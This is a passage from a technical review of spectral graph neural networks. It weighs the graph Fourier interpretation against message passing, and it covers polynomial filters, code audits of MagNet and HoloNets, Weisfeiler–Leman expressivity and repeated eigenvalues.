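In classical Fourier analysis, frequency is tied to translation. Sliding a wave $e^{\mathrm{i}\omega t}$ along the line only multiplies it by a constant, so a frequency has the same meaning everywhere on the line. A general graph has no operation that moves every node one place along, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that its Laplacian eigenvectors are not a Fourier basis in the classical sense. (They say that Guo and colleagues attribute the problem to the step from continuous to discrete domains, but that cannot be the reason, because the discrete Fourier transform works.) *Spectral Graph Learning* (2026), a history of these terms, calls "graph frequency" an analogy, also because graphs lack a general translation operation.

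Guo and colleagues illustrated the problem with a three-dimensional mesh of a horse. They plotted the eigenvectors on its surface and found that many did not oscillate across the whole body the way Fourier modes would.

A much smaller structure has the same effect. Suppose that two nodes in a graph of a million each have only one neighbour, and that they share it. If a signal is $+1$ on one of them, $-1$ on the other and 0 elsewhere, the two values cancel at the shared neighbour and reach no other node. The signal is therefore an eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian, with eigenvalue 1, but it does not resemble a wave because it is zero on 999,998 nodes.

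Its eigenvalue is still informative. Each of the two edges contributes 1 to the Dirichlet energy and the signal's squared length is 2, so its frequency is 1. Ordering patterns by how much they change across edges does not require translation, only edges. The ordering also predicts filter behaviour correctly. The filter $1-\lambda$ should delete this signal, and it does, because both nodes receive the same value from their one neighbour. The frequency does not show where a pattern lies or how far it extends. If the graph contains many such pairs of nodes, all of their patterns have frequency 1 and every filter $g(L)$ multiplies them by the same number.

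Jiang and colleagues compare using Laplacian eigenvectors to diagonalising the connections between an image's pixels instead of taking its Fourier transform. But on a rectangular grid where each pixel is connected to those above, below, left and right, the two are very close. One can choose the eigenvectors of the plain Laplacian to be products of a horizontal cosine and a vertical cosine, the patterns that JPEG compression uses, and on a ring of nodes one can choose the ordinary Fourier modes. The Laplacian does lose information about direction. On a square image, horizontal and vertical stripes of the same width have the same eigenvalue, so no Laplacian filter can treat them differently.

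They also object that frequencies do not reflect node features, because the eigenvalues depend only on the edges. The eigenvalues do, but the transform $U^\top x$ measures how much of each pattern the features contain. NT and Maehara used this transform to locate the useful part of Cora's features.

### The polynomial that fits every response

Papers on spectral GNNs usually describe a polynomial filter as an approximation to some ideal response. Jiang and colleagues object that an exact fit always exists if the eigenvalues are distinct. Let $\theta_i$ be the desired multiplier at frequency $\lambda_i$, for each of the $n$ frequencies. The coefficients $a_k$ of a polynomial of degree $n-1$ must satisfy

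$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \lambda_1 & \cdots & \lambda_1^{n-1} \\ \vdots & \vdots & & \vdots \\ 1 & \lambda_n & \cdots & \lambda_n^{n-1} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} a_0 \\ \vdots \\ a_{n-1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \theta_1 \\ \vdots \\ \theta_n \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left is a Vandermonde matrix. Its determinant is the product of all the differences $\lambda_j - \lambda_i$ with $i < j$, so the system has exactly one solution when the eigenvalues are all different. The three-node path has frequencies 0, 1 and 2. Keeping only the middle pattern requires the multipliers 0, 1 and 0, which give the solution $g(\lambda) = 2\lambda - \lambda^2$.

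Jiang and colleagues conclude that new families of polynomials are merely new ways to search for the same coefficients. They also conclude that the resulting model is message passing, whatever its motivation, because a polynomial of degree $K$ combines features from up to $K$ steps away.

The algebra is right but has little bearing on the filters people use. Cora has 2,708 nodes, so an exact fit could need degree 2,707, whereas ChebNet typically uses a degree of about 2. At that degree the polynomial is only an approximation. An exact fit would also mean returning to one free parameter per frequency, a design that did worse than low-degree polynomials on the MNIST digits.

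The fit also has a mathematical limit. If two eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, their rows in the matrix are identical, so no polynomial can give the two eigenvectors different multipliers. This happens in any graph that contains more than one of the pairs of nodes described above.

The matrix would also contain entries too large for double-precision arithmetic, which stops near $10^{308}$. Cora's largest eigenvalue is 2, so one entry would be $2^{2707}$, about $10^{815}$. A better basis than powers of $\lambda$ avoids such entries but does not solve the underlying difficulty that some of the frequencies are very close together. With 2,708 of them between 0 and 2, at least two must lie within 0.001 of each other.

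A filter that fits one graph exactly may behave very differently on another. Suppose the frequencies are 0, 1 and 1.001 and the desired multipliers are 0, 0 and 1. The quadratic that fits these values exactly is approximately $g(\lambda) = 999\,\lambda(\lambda-1)$. If a small change to the graph moves the last frequency from 1.001 to 1.002, its multiplier doubles. If another graph has a pattern at frequency 2, the same filter amplifies that pattern almost 2,000 times.

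Different polynomial families of the same degree can express the same filters, as Jiang and colleagues imply. But Wang and Zhang concluded in *How Powerful are Spectral Graph Neural Networks* that the choice of family can affect how well training optimises the coefficients.

### Simple filters as protection

Guo and colleagues call the limits on expressive filters "fundamental barriers that naturally protect stability and generalization", whereas researchers usually treat low-degree filters as a compromise made because higher degrees take more computation or are harder to train. The numerical example makes their view plausible, because a response that separates nearby frequencies must be steep, and a steep response turns small changes in the graph into large changes in the output.

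Guo and colleagues believe that this protection has also hidden the weakness of the Fourier analogy. A low-degree polynomial never singles out one eigenvector from its neighbours in the spectrum, so a network built from such filters can classify well even if individual eigenvectors mean nothing. This is a strong argument against treating good benchmark results as support for the graph Fourier basis. It also puts Guo and colleagues at odds with Jiang and colleagues, who complain that truncated polynomials underuse the higher powers.

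Later work gives some support for the link with generalisation. *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* (2026) relates the generalisation gap to how strongly a filter amplifies frequencies. Its experiments added a spectral penalty during training on Chameleon and Squirrel, two heterophilic graphs of linked Wikipedia pages, and on Cora and Citeseer. The penalty improved test accuracy on all four graphs only with the Chebyshev basis, so controlling the spectrum doesn't help equally in every parametrisation.

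However, if steep responses make a filter fragile, then the frequency response explains something important about the network. Guo and colleagues' argument therefore strengthens the case for studying the function $g$, even though it weakens the case that the eigenvectors are meaningful.

### Low-pass filtering counted in hops

Jiang and colleagues agree that GCNs favour smooth signals but reject the usual explanation. Wu and colleagues had proved that self-loops lower the largest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian. Jiang and colleagues reply that a theorem about eigenvalues does not establish how propagation changes a signal. This is a fair criticism of the theorem on its own, since the theorem holds for the bipartite graph with 99 neighbours per node, but that graph's filter is not low-pass.

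The missing step, though, is the GCN's response. The propagation matrix $S$ multiplies each pattern by $1 - \tilde\lambda$, which runs from 1 down to about $-0.5$ on Cora. Together with the eigenvalue bound, this response shows that the filter is low-pass on Cora, so Jiang and colleagues are wrong to say that spectral theory cannot establish this.

Their alternative treats the number of propagation steps, or hops, as if it were time. They write $X[t] = S^t X$ for the features after $t$ hops. In ordinary signal processing, the rule $y[t] = x[t] + x[t-1]$ multiplies a wave $e^{\mathrm{i}\omega t}$ by $1 + e^{-\mathrm{i}\omega}$. The size of this multiplier is $2|\cos(\omega/2)|$, which falls from 2 for the slowest wave to 0 for the fastest, so the rule is a low-pass filter. Since

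$$(I+S)X = X[0] + X[1]$$

has the same form, Jiang and colleagues conclude that message passing itself produces the low-pass behaviour.

However, $\omega$ measures change from one hop to the next, not change across edges. The matrix $-S$ is also fixed and also moves features along edges. If it replaces $S$, the sum $X[0] + X[1]$ keeps the same form and the same response in $\omega$, but it now equals $(I - S)X$, the normalised Laplacian applied to $X$, which removes the smoothest pattern. The hop-indexed argument gives the right answer for $S$ only because $S$ preserves smooth signals, which is a fact about its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. With the original $S$, a pattern that $S$ multiplies by $\mu$ is multiplied by $1 + \mu = 2 - \lambda$ in the sum $X[0] + X[1]$, and this is the spectral response.

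The argument also doesn't match the GCN as people use it. The matrix $I + S$ corresponds to the tied filter that Kipf and Welling had before renormalisation, whereas a GCN layer computes $SX = X[1]$. This is a pure shift by one hop, which passes every $\omega$ at full strength. Taken literally, the argument implies that the GCN is neither low-pass nor high-pass.

The sceptics are still right that we can understand without eigenvectors why averaging a node with its neighbours tends to reduce the differences between them. But eigenvalues are needed to say how quickly each pattern shrinks and to find the graphs where averaging doesn't reduce these differences.

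### The GCN's coefficients

Jiang and colleagues also argue that the GCN is not truly a first-order Chebyshev filter, because its tied response $2 - \lambda$ has coefficients 2 and $-1$, while they say a first-order Chebyshev polynomial would have coefficients 1 and 1. They are right that the tie does not follow from Chebyshev theory, but neither do coefficients of 1 and 1. A first-order Chebyshev filter can be any weighted sum of the polynomials 1 and $\lambda - 1$. Weights of 1 and $-1$ give $1 - (\lambda - 1) = 2 - \lambda$, so the tied filter is a first-order Chebyshev filter. Only the later renormalisation takes the GCN outside that family on the original graph.

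Jiang and colleagues say the choice works because it aggregates over direct neighbours with self-loops, while a supporter of the spectral view would say it works because its frequency response suits smooth labels. On an undirected graph, both explanations describe the same matrix, so the GCN's accuracy is not evidence for one over the other.

### What MagNet computes

Jiang and colleagues also audited the code of two networks for directed graphs and reported that implementation errors explain the networks' accuracy. Directed graphs are hard for spectral methods because the adjacency matrix is no longer symmetric and may lack a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors.

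*MagNet* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) solved this with complex numbers. An edge in both directions has weight 1. A one-way edge has weight $\frac12 e^{2\pi\mathrm{i}q}$ along its direction and $\frac12 e^{-2\pi\mathrm{i}q}$ against it, where $q$ sets how much direction matters. At $q=0$ the graph is effectively undirected, and at $q=\frac14$ the two weights are $\mathrm{i}/2$ and $-\mathrm{i}/2$. Let $M$ be the matrix of these weights, normalised by degree. It equals its own conjugate transpose, so the Laplacian $I - M$ has orthogonal eigenvectors and real eigenvalues between 0 and 2. MagNet's filters are Chebyshev polynomials of this Laplacian.

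Jiang and colleagues report that the code subtracts the identity matrix once too often and so uses $-M$ in place of $I - M$. With two Chebyshev terms, and leaving out the nonlinearities, they reduce the output of a layer to

$$XW_1 + \mathrm{Re}(M)\,XW_2 + \mathrm{Im}(M)\,XW_3.$$

The first two terms combine a node's own features with its neighbours' features, using separate weights. GraphSAGE, a standard message-passing network, does almost the same, but it averages over neighbours, while MagNet normalises by the degrees at both ends of an edge. The last term compares incoming with outgoing neighbours. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the error accidentally made MagNet a good message-passing network, and that a corrected version would perform like ChebNet.

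The reduction is useful, but the supposed error is part of the published method. Zhang and colleagues define the rescaled Laplacian as $\frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}}L - I$, just as in ChebNet. With $\lambda_{\max} \approx 2$, this is $(I - M) - I = -M$, exactly what the code computes. Nor would removing the subtraction change what a two-term layer can express, since

$$XW_1 + (I-M)XW_2 = X(W_1 + W_2) - MXW_2,$$

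and training can choose the weights freely in either version. MagNet is a message-passing network because of its formula, with or without a bug.

Accuracy after a correction would be the natural test, but Jiang and colleagues give no such figures. A companion paper from the same group, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scale-aware Message Passing For Graph Node Classification*, includes accuracies for MagNet, presumably with the published code. In percent, they are:

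| Dataset | MagNet | ChebNet | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 87.6 | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| Cora-ML | 79.7 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| CiteSeer | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.7 |
| WikiCS | 74.7 | 76.9 | 79.3 |
| Chameleon | 58.2 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Squirrel | 39.0 | 38.5 | 44.6 |

MagNet is closer to ChebNet than to GraphSAGE on every dataset, although the differences on CiteSeer are negligible. Jiang and colleagues expect the *corrected* model to behave this way. Outside Telegram, MagNet has no advantage over ChebNet that an error could explain.

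Their explanation of the Telegram results is more convincing. They replaced every node's features with the constant 1 and trained Dir-GNN, a message-passing network that treats incoming and outgoing neighbours separately. It scored 93.0% with symmetric normalisation but only 38.0% when each node averaged over its neighbours. Averaging ones always gives 1, so it erases all information about degree. A perceptron given only each node's incoming and outgoing degree, without message passing, scored 89.4%. MagNet's normalisation preserves degree information while GraphSAGE's discards it, which would account for much of the gap between them on this dataset.

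### HoloNets and the missing hops

Koke and Cremers (2023), in *HoloNets*, agree with the sceptics that reliance on the graph Fourier transform is superfluous. They define $g(A)$ for an asymmetric matrix through an integral in the complex plane, which gives the usual sum of powers when $g$ is a polynomial. They still keep a frequency response, which on directed graphs can involve derivatives of $g$ as well as its values.

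Their example is a directed path of three nodes, whose adjacency matrix has 0 as its only eigenvalue. Their general formula then becomes

$$g(A) = g(0)I + g'(0)A + \tfrac12 g''(0)A^2.$$

The derivatives at 0 are the weights that the filter gives to nodes one and two steps away. A list of multipliers at the eigenvalues would contain only $g(0)$ and omit both weights. Message passing is clearly the simpler description here, and the sceptics have a stronger case than they do on undirected graphs.

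The audit of HoloNets is also stronger than that of MagNet. Jiang and colleagues examined ComplexFaberConv, the module behind the reported results on Chameleon and Squirrel. It should combine features from several hops, through products such as $AAX$. According to their reading of the code, it repeats a single hop with different coefficients:

$$A^\top X W_0 + \tfrac12 A^\top X W_1 + \dots + 2^{-k}A^\top X W_k = A^\top X\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{k} 2^{-j}W_j\Big).$$

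Collecting terms gives the right-hand side, which has one hop and one effective weight matrix. If this reading is correct, accuracy on those two datasets is not evidence for higher-order filters.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the mixture of coefficients helped training, and they varied the coefficients in Dir-GNN to support this. With node features scaled to unit length, accuracy stayed between 78.86% and 79.91%. Without that scaling, it ranged from 19.58% to 79.47% on Chameleon and from 19.49% to 79.22% on Squirrel. Scale evidently matters, but the experiment did not test the mixture inside HoloNets. A simpler explanation is that separating the two edge directions already helps a great deal. In the companion paper, Dir-GNN scored 79.7% on Chameleon and 75.6% on Squirrel, compared with 64.8% and 46.3% for a GCN.

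Here too, Jiang and colleagues do not report accuracy for corrected code. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Koke and Cremers appear to have published a reply. The other HoloNets results come from FaberNet, a version that does combine several hops. Jiang and colleagues allege no error in those results and attribute FaberNet's accuracy to the combination of hops. Koke and Cremers could accept that explanation and keep their own, since FaberNet's filters are polynomials in the adjacency matrix and its transpose.

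## The view that the two descriptions are complementary, and where their equivalence ends

Vasileiou and colleagues take a middle position, regarding filters and message passing as overlapping ways to define functions on graphs. They prefer filters for studying smoothing, bottlenecks and communities, and message passing for studying directed graphs and which graphs a network can distinguish.

The first version of their paper, from February 2026, described the two kinds of network in its title as "two sides of the same coin" and argued for unifying them. In the later version, which has a new title, they write that they want only to explain where the two overlap and where they differ, not to merge them into one class of models. The change is smaller than the titles suggest, because the first version already described the two as "often equivalent but not the same", and an appendix to the later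 one still argues for a unified formalism.

### Two kinds of indifference

A node's neighbours have no natural order, but a computer has to store them in one. If a layer processes each neighbourhood separately, its result should not depend on that order. Vasileiou and colleagues derive message passing from this requirement. One form that satisfies it is

$$x_i' = \phi\Big(x_i, \sum_{j \sim i} \kappa(x_j)\Big),$$

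where $\kappa$ and $\phi$ are trained functions. With suitable choices of the two, this form can approximate any continuous function of a fixed-size neighbourhood that ignores the neighbours' order.

Spectral networks follow from a different requirement, that their output should not depend on the arbitrary choices a computer makes when it calculates eigenvectors. If all the eigenvalues differ, the only choice is the sign of each eigenvector, but repeated eigenvalues leave more freedom. The normalised Laplacian of a triangle has eigenvalue 0 once and 3/2 twice, and every nonzero signal whose three values add up to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3/2. Any two orthogonal signals of this kind can serve as the eigenvectors. The choice does not affect a filter's output, because the filter multiplies all such signals by the same number, $g(3/2)$.

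Filters are only one way to meet this requirement. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that the usual spectral layer has no guarantee comparable to the one for message passing. Nobody has shown that the spectral layer can approximate every continuous function that does not depend on the choice of eigenvectors.

### Polynomial filters as rounds of message passing

A polynomial filter of degree $K$ is exactly $K$ rounds of linear message passing. Let each node start with $z^{(0)} = x$ and compute $z^{(k)} = S z^{(k-1)}$ in round $k$, while keeping its earlier results. After the last round, each node adds up its own stored values with weights $a_k$, which gives

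$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} a_k z^{(k)} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} a_k S^k x.$$

There is no nonlinearity until this sum is complete. Since $S = I - L_{\mathrm{sym}}$, any polynomial in the normalised Laplacian can be rewritten in this form.

Message passing can apply the filter $2\lambda - \lambda^2$, which keeps only the middle pattern of the three-node path, without computing an eigenvector. The filter equals $1 - (1-\lambda)^2$, so its output is $x - S^2x$. Starting from $(4, 0, 0)$, the first round gives $(0, 2\sqrt2, 0)$ and the second gives $(2, 0, 2)$. Subtracting the second result from the original signal leaves $(2, 0, -2)$, which is twice the middle pattern $(1, 0, -1)$.

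The reverse translation needs nonlinearities. When $\kappa$ and $\phi$ are small ReLU networks, Vasileiou and colleagues reproduce the message-passing layer exactly with a stack of spectral layers that use the adjacency matrix $A$ and polynomials of degree 0 or 1. Layers of degree 0 compute $\kappa$ at every node, one layer of degree 1 sums over the neighbours, and more layers of degree 0 compute $\phi$. ReLU would erase negative features, so the network stores both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, whose difference is $x$. If $\kappa$ and $\phi$ have two layers each, the stack has five layers, and only one of them passes information between nodes.

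This result shows that the two families contain the same functions, but it is weak evidence that frequencies explain what a message-passing network does. The construction relies mostly on layers of degree 0, which have the same response at every frequency, and on the nonlinearities between them. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that studies of polynomial filters often reduce to arguments about message passing and use nothing specifically spectral.

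### Which graphs a network can tell apart

The standard measure of what message passing can distinguish is the Weisfeiler–Leman test, also known as colour refinement, which compares two graphs. Each node starts with a colour that represents its features, or all nodes start with the same colour if they have none. In each round, every node receives a new colour determined by its old colour and its neighbours' colours, counting repeats. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are not isomorphic. If the colours stop changing before that happens, the test is inconclusive.

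A ring of six nodes has the same number of nodes and edges as two separate triangles, and every node in both graphs has two neighbours. If the nodes have no features, each node has two neighbours of its own colour in every round, so all twelve nodes keep matching colours. A message-passing network cannot distinguish the two graphs either, because each of its layers computes the same function of the same inputs at all twelve nodes.

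The eigenvalues do distinguish these graphs. The ring has the normalised frequencies 0, ½, ½, 3/2, 3/2 and 2, while the two triangles have 0 twice and 3/2 four times. Yet a spectral network cannot use the difference, because a filter acts only on the frequencies that a signal contains. If every node starts with the feature 1, the signal has frequency 0 in both graphs, so any filter multiplies it by $g(0)$, and ReLU then leaves it constant.

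Vasileiou and colleagues state a general theorem about networks whose layers apply a continuous response to the eigenvalues of $S$, add a bias and apply a nonlinearity, and whose final output sums over the nodes. According to the theorem, these networks separate exactly the pairs of graphs that colour refinement separates, provided that a finite number of message-passing layers with sum aggregation can compute the product $Sx$.

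Without the condition, $S$ could be a diagonal matrix whose entries identify the graph, and the network would only have to read the answer from those entries. The adjacency matrix and both Laplacians satisfy the condition.

These networks separate *no more* than colour refinement does. The proof approximates each response by a polynomial and then uses the translation into message passing. The response need not be continuous when only two given graphs are compared, because they have finitely many frequencies and some polynomial matches the response at all of them. The sceptics make the same point about exact polynomial fits, and it is sufficient here because the theorem sets no limit on the polynomial's degree.

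The proof that they separate *no less* covers only $S = A$, and this half of the theorem is false for the Laplacians. The plain Laplacian maps a constant signal to zero on every graph. If all nodes start with the same feature, their features therefore stay equal across nodes, and the network cannot separate any two graphs with the same number of nodes. Colour refinement, however, can separate a path of four nodes from a star of four nodes by their degrees. The normalised Laplacian fails in a similar way when all nodes within each graph have the same degree, as in a ring of six nodes and a six-node graph in which every node has three neighbours. Adding each node's degree to its features solves the problem for both Laplacians.

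### One network for all graphs

Approximation is a more demanding standard than separation because it requires a single network to come close to the desired output on every graph in the data, while separation allows a different network for each pair of graphs.

If all the eigenvalues lie in one bounded interval, polynomial networks meet this standard too. Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous response as closely as desired over the whole interval, and Vasileiou and colleagues show that the resulting errors stay under control through a fixed number of layers. The eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian always lie between 0 and 2, so this case covers most GNNs in use.

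The necessary degree can be high, however. *How Powerful are Spectral Graph Neural Networks* gives a bound for approximating a response $g$ on this interval with a polynomial of degree $K$. With a suitable polynomial, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{(K+1)!\,2^K}\max_{0\le\lambda\le2}\big|g^{(K+1)}(\lambda)\big|.$$

This guarantees an error below 0.01 at degree 3 for $g(\lambda) = \sin\lambda$, but for $\sin 20\lambda$ the same guarantee requires degree 29, which means 29 rounds of message passing.

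Without a bound on the eigenvalues, polynomial networks can fail entirely. Vasileiou and colleagues use complete graphs, in which every node is joined to every other. With $n+1$ nodes, the constant signal is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $n$. If every node starts with $1/(n+1)$, so that the features add up to 1, applying the response $\sin$ to the eigenvalues of $A$ gives an output that adds up to $\sin n$.

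A fixed polynomial network with ReLU cannot match this function as $n$ grows. Its output is piecewise polynomial in $n$ with finitely many pieces, so beyond some size it is a single polynomial. A polynomial is either constant or unbounded, whereas $\sin n$ stays between −1 and 1 without converging. This failure does not occur with the normalised Laplacian, because the same signal then has frequency 0 in every complete graph.

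Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that message passing fails here as well, but this is true only if its functions are restricted, for example to ReLU networks. Their definition allows any continuous $\kappa$ and $\phi$. If every message is the number 1, aggregating the messages gives each node's number of neighbours, $n$. The update can then multiply the node's feature by $\sin n$, so one layer gives exactly the required output. The example therefore shows a difference between two ways of parametrising a function, not a limitation of passing messages between neighbours.

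### What a linear filter can produce on one graph

On a single graph with fixed features, even a network without nonlinearities can be very flexible. Wang and Zhang proved that networks of the form $g(L_{\mathrm{sym}})XW$ can produce any one-dimensional output (one number per node) if no eigenvalue repeats and no frequency is missing from the features.

The first step of the proof is to choose weights $w$ so that the combined feature $Xw$ contains every frequency. Such weights exist because the weights that remove any one frequency form only a thin set, and finitely many thin sets cannot cover all the choices. The second step is to divide the desired amount of each frequency by its amount in $Xw$. The quotients are the necessary multipliers, and a polynomial can match these values exactly because the frequencies all differ.

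Suppose a filter on the three-node path must move a feature from one end to the other, turning the input $(4, 0, 0)$ into the target $(0, 0, 4)$. The input contains the three patterns in the amounts 1, 2 and 1, and the target contains them in the amounts 1, −2 and 1. The filter must therefore multiply the patterns by 1, −1 and 1, which gives $g(\lambda) = 2(1-\lambda)^2 - 1$.

A repeated eigenvalue blocks this method because two patterns with the same frequency receive the same multiplier, so their relative proportions cannot change. In a triangle with the input $(1, 0, 0)$, every filter gives the second and third nodes equal values, so no filter of any degree can produce the target $(0, 1, 0)$. A filter also cannot create a frequency that the input lacks, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

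No choice of weights can compensate for a missing frequency, but with several features the weights can sometimes compensate for a repeated eigenvalue. For example, if every node has a feature that is 1 at that node and 0 elsewhere, the weights can produce any output without using the graph. The theorem covers only one output per node. Wang and Zhang prove that when several outputs share a single filter, some targets are unreachable unless the node features are linearly independent, so they give each output its own filter.

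The theorem is consistent with the limit set by colour refinement, even though a network that can produce any output can give any two nodes different values. Wang and Zhang prove that when the theorem's conditions hold, the graph and its features have no symmetry, and colour refinement can already distinguish all the nodes. The featureless ring of six nodes violates both conditions.

### How often eigenvalues repeat

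Wang and Zhang call repeated eigenvalues rare, reporting that on average less than 1% of eigenvalues are "multiple" across ten benchmark graphs. But Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Expressive Power of Spectral Graph Neural Networks with Eigenvalue Correction*, found many repeats in graphs with the same ten names. The number of distinct eigenvalues was 97.7% of the total on Photo, 81.2% on Cora, 49.2% on Chameleon and 38.5% on Pubmed.

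A difference in counting probably explains the conflict. *Label Deconvolution for Node Representation Learning on Large-scale Attributed Graphs* (2023), which follows Wang and Zhang's analysis and also arrives at less than 1%, measures repeated eigenvalues as a share of the distinct eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue that occurs ten thousand times counts once. Pubmed has 19,717 eigenvalues but only 7,595 distinct ones. If most of the repeats are at a few values, both figures can be right.

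The count by Lu and colleagues is more useful for judging what a filter can do. They prove that a filter on a graph with $k$ distinct eigenvalues has at most $k$ different multipliers, whatever the filter's degree. They also find that repeated eigenvalues are especially common at frequency 1, as one would expect in graphs where many pairs of nodes share their only neighbour.

Their remedy is to change the eigenvalues. After sorting them from $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_{n-1}$, Lu and colleagues replace each one with

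$$\lambda_i' = \beta\lambda_i + (1-\beta)\frac{2i}{n-1},$$

where $\beta$ controls how much of the original frequency remains. For any $\beta$ below 1, the new values all differ. The cost is the symmetry from which Vasileiou and colleagues derive spectral networks. If an eigenvalue repeats, the computer chooses its eigenvectors arbitrarily, and the correction then gives those arbitrary eigenvectors different frequencies. In a triangle, two equally valid choices would lead to two different filters. The extra flexibility comes partly from information that is not in the graph.

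### Beyond polynomial filters

There are several ways to go further without relying on an arbitrary choice of eigenvectors. One is to make the filter itself nonlinear. Vasileiou and colleagues describe a layer of this kind by Lin, Talmon and Levie (2024). If all eigenvalues differ, the layer first computes the part of the signal that belongs to each eigenvector $u_i$ and divides it by its size:

$$\frac{u_i u_i^\top x}{|u_i^\top x|}.$$

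If the signal contains that pattern, the result is $u_i$ with a sign fixed by the data. The layer then multiplies it by a trained function of the sizes of *all* the components. An ordinary filter always multiplies frequency 2 by the same number, but this layer could suppress frequency 2 when the signal has a strong component at frequency 0 and not otherwise. An extended version handles repeated eigenvalues.

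Spatio-spectral networks, which Geisler, Kosmala and colleagues introduced in 2024, combine ordinary message passing with a filter that acts directly on a limited number of eigenvectors, typically those with the lowest frequencies. The filter lets distant nodes influence each other in one layer, where a polynomial filter might need dozens of rounds of message passing. On any fixed graph, a polynomial of high enough degree could reproduce the same linear filter, so the main benefit of filtering the eigenvectors directly is that information travels further for the same amount of computation. These networks use positional encodings, extra node features computed from the eigenvectors, to separate graphs that colour refinement cannot.

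#### Filters on pairs of nodes

Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Spectrum Graph Neural Network*, extended filters from nodes to pairs of nodes. Their signal is a matrix $E$ with one number for each pair, and the response depends on two frequencies:

$$E' = \sum_{i,j} g(\lambda_i, \lambda_j)\, u_i u_i^\top E\, u_j u_j^\top.$$

Ordinary filters are the special case that uses only the terms with $i = j$. If $g$ is a polynomial, the sum consists of terms such as $L^aEL^b$, which spread the values along the edges of either node in the pair.

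This is enough to separate the ring from the two triangles. Let $E$ be the adjacency matrix and take $g(\lambda_i, \lambda_j) = \lambda_i$, so that $E' = L_{\mathrm{sym}}A$. For two adjacent nodes, the entry of $E'$ is 1 minus half the number of neighbours they share. It is 1 in the ring, where adjacent nodes share no neighbours, and ½ in a triangle, where they share one.

Wang and colleagues prove that networks with polynomial pair filters cannot separate anything that a version of colour refinement on pairs does not. The networks can match this refinement if no eigenvalue repeats and the pair signal contains every pair of frequencies. The experiments are broadly consistent with this: on six cycle-counting tasks, normalised errors were 0.005–0.033 for the new network, 0.007–0.034 for message passing on pairs and 0.146–0.358 for ordinary message passing. These tests computed all the eigenvectors,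 which is practical only for small graphs.

For large graphs, they use a shortcut that draws on both traditions. It filters the node features, passes them through an attention layer that learns weights for the neighbours, and filters them again. The attention layer supplies the terms with $i \ne j$, because it generally moves features between frequencies. On three heterophilic graphs, replacing the attention layer with the identity lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 51.0% on Texas and from 39.6% to 34.6% on Squirrel, but only from 54.4% to 53.8% on Roman Empire.

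Wang and colleagues' theoretical case for using pairs on such graphs is less convincing. They prove that for some ways of dividing a connected graph into classes, an ordinary filter that never mixes different classes must be a multiple of the identity, and so cannot average within a class. The theorem applies once the number of classes exceeds a threshold that depends on the graph, but its statement gives no useful bound on that threshold, and the claim is almost trivial if every node has its own class.

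#### Networks that receive the eigenvectors

Many networks use spectral information as input, for instance as positional encodings or as distances derived from random walks. Hordan, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) studied a general family of such networks in *Spectral Graph Neural Networks are Incomplete on Graphs with a Simple Spectrum*. Each pair of nodes $i$ and $j$ receives the product $u_k(i)\,u_k(j)$ for every available eigenvector $u_k$. Flipping the sign of $u_k$ leaves the product unchanged, so the network does not depend on the choice of sign.

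Even when no eigenvalue repeats, this family cannot separate all graphs. The core of the counterexample is a pair of structures, each with 12 nodes in three blocks of four and six eigenvector-like columns. An enlarged version makes the columns orthonormal, as actual eigenvectors must be. Within each block, every node has the same collection of products, so the network cannot tell the four nodes apart. The two structures match on each block separately, but no single choice of signs makes them match on all three at once. Mathematicians have known since 1982 how to compare such graphs in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the task does not explain the failure.

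The counterexample depends on eigenvectors with many zeros. If all eigenvalues differ and the eigenvectors of a graph with $n$ nodes contain fewer than $n$ zeros in total, at least one node has no zero in any of them. The products of that node's entries with the other nodes' entries then determine all the signs and therefore the complete eigenvectors. Hordan and colleagues prove that the family separates all graphs of this kind.

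Real datasets vary greatly in how far they meet these conditions. All eigenvalues were distinct in 99.9% of the graphs made from MNIST digits, but in only 40.7% of the ZINC molecules and 22.1% of the graphs in PROTEINS. The guarantee does not apply to the remaining graphs.

Hordan and colleagues also built a network that updates the eigenvectors along with the node features, and it separates the counterexample after two rounds. Whether it separates all graphs without repeated eigenvalues is still open. On the MNIST graphs, the added power helped mainly when the networks received few eigenvectors. The new network scored 61.0% against 48.5% for the original design when both received three eigenvectors, and 91.4% against 90.1% when both received sixteen.

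Vasileiou and colleagues argue that positional encodings should count as a separate design choice, because message-passing and spectral networks can both use them. If only one of the two networks being compared receives eigenvectors as input, a difference in accuracy may be due to that input rather than to how the networks process their features.

### Where the three views predict different results

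Accuracy alone cannot decide between two descriptions of the same matrix, but the views do lead to different expectations about controlled experiments.

- **Do richer filters classify better?** On the spectral view, a more flexible response should help when the labels are not smooth, and the learned response should favour the frequencies that the labels contain. The sceptics expect the advantage to vanish once a message-passing network has the same number of hops and equally careful tuning. If the descriptions are complementary, lasting advantages should come mainly from networks outside the equivalence, such as those with pair filters.
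- **Why do deep networks fail?** A strong spectral account predicts that accuracy falls when repeated filtering removes the differences between classes, at a rate set by the eigenvalues. The sceptics would expect the eigenvalues to add little once the number of hops and the weights are known. On the complementary view, eigenvalues can correctly predict how fast features become alike even if something else, such as a failure of training, causes the loss of accuracy.
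- **What makes a network robust, or helps it generalise?** If the response matters, two networks with the same number of hops but differently shaped responses should differ in both respects. Vasileiou and colleagues also expect the position of the nonlinearities to matter. Bounds on the stability of message passing can grow exponentially with depth, while those for filters grow at most linearly with the degree, but the gap largely disappears if both kinds of network apply a nonlinearity only after every $K$ steps.

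## Why repeated low-pass filtering makes node features alike

The filter description predicts that after enough low-pass layers, only the lowest-frequency component of the node features is left. For linear layers, this is a theorem with a short proof. With weights and nonlinearities, it holds under a condition on the weights that many networks don't meet.

### The linear case

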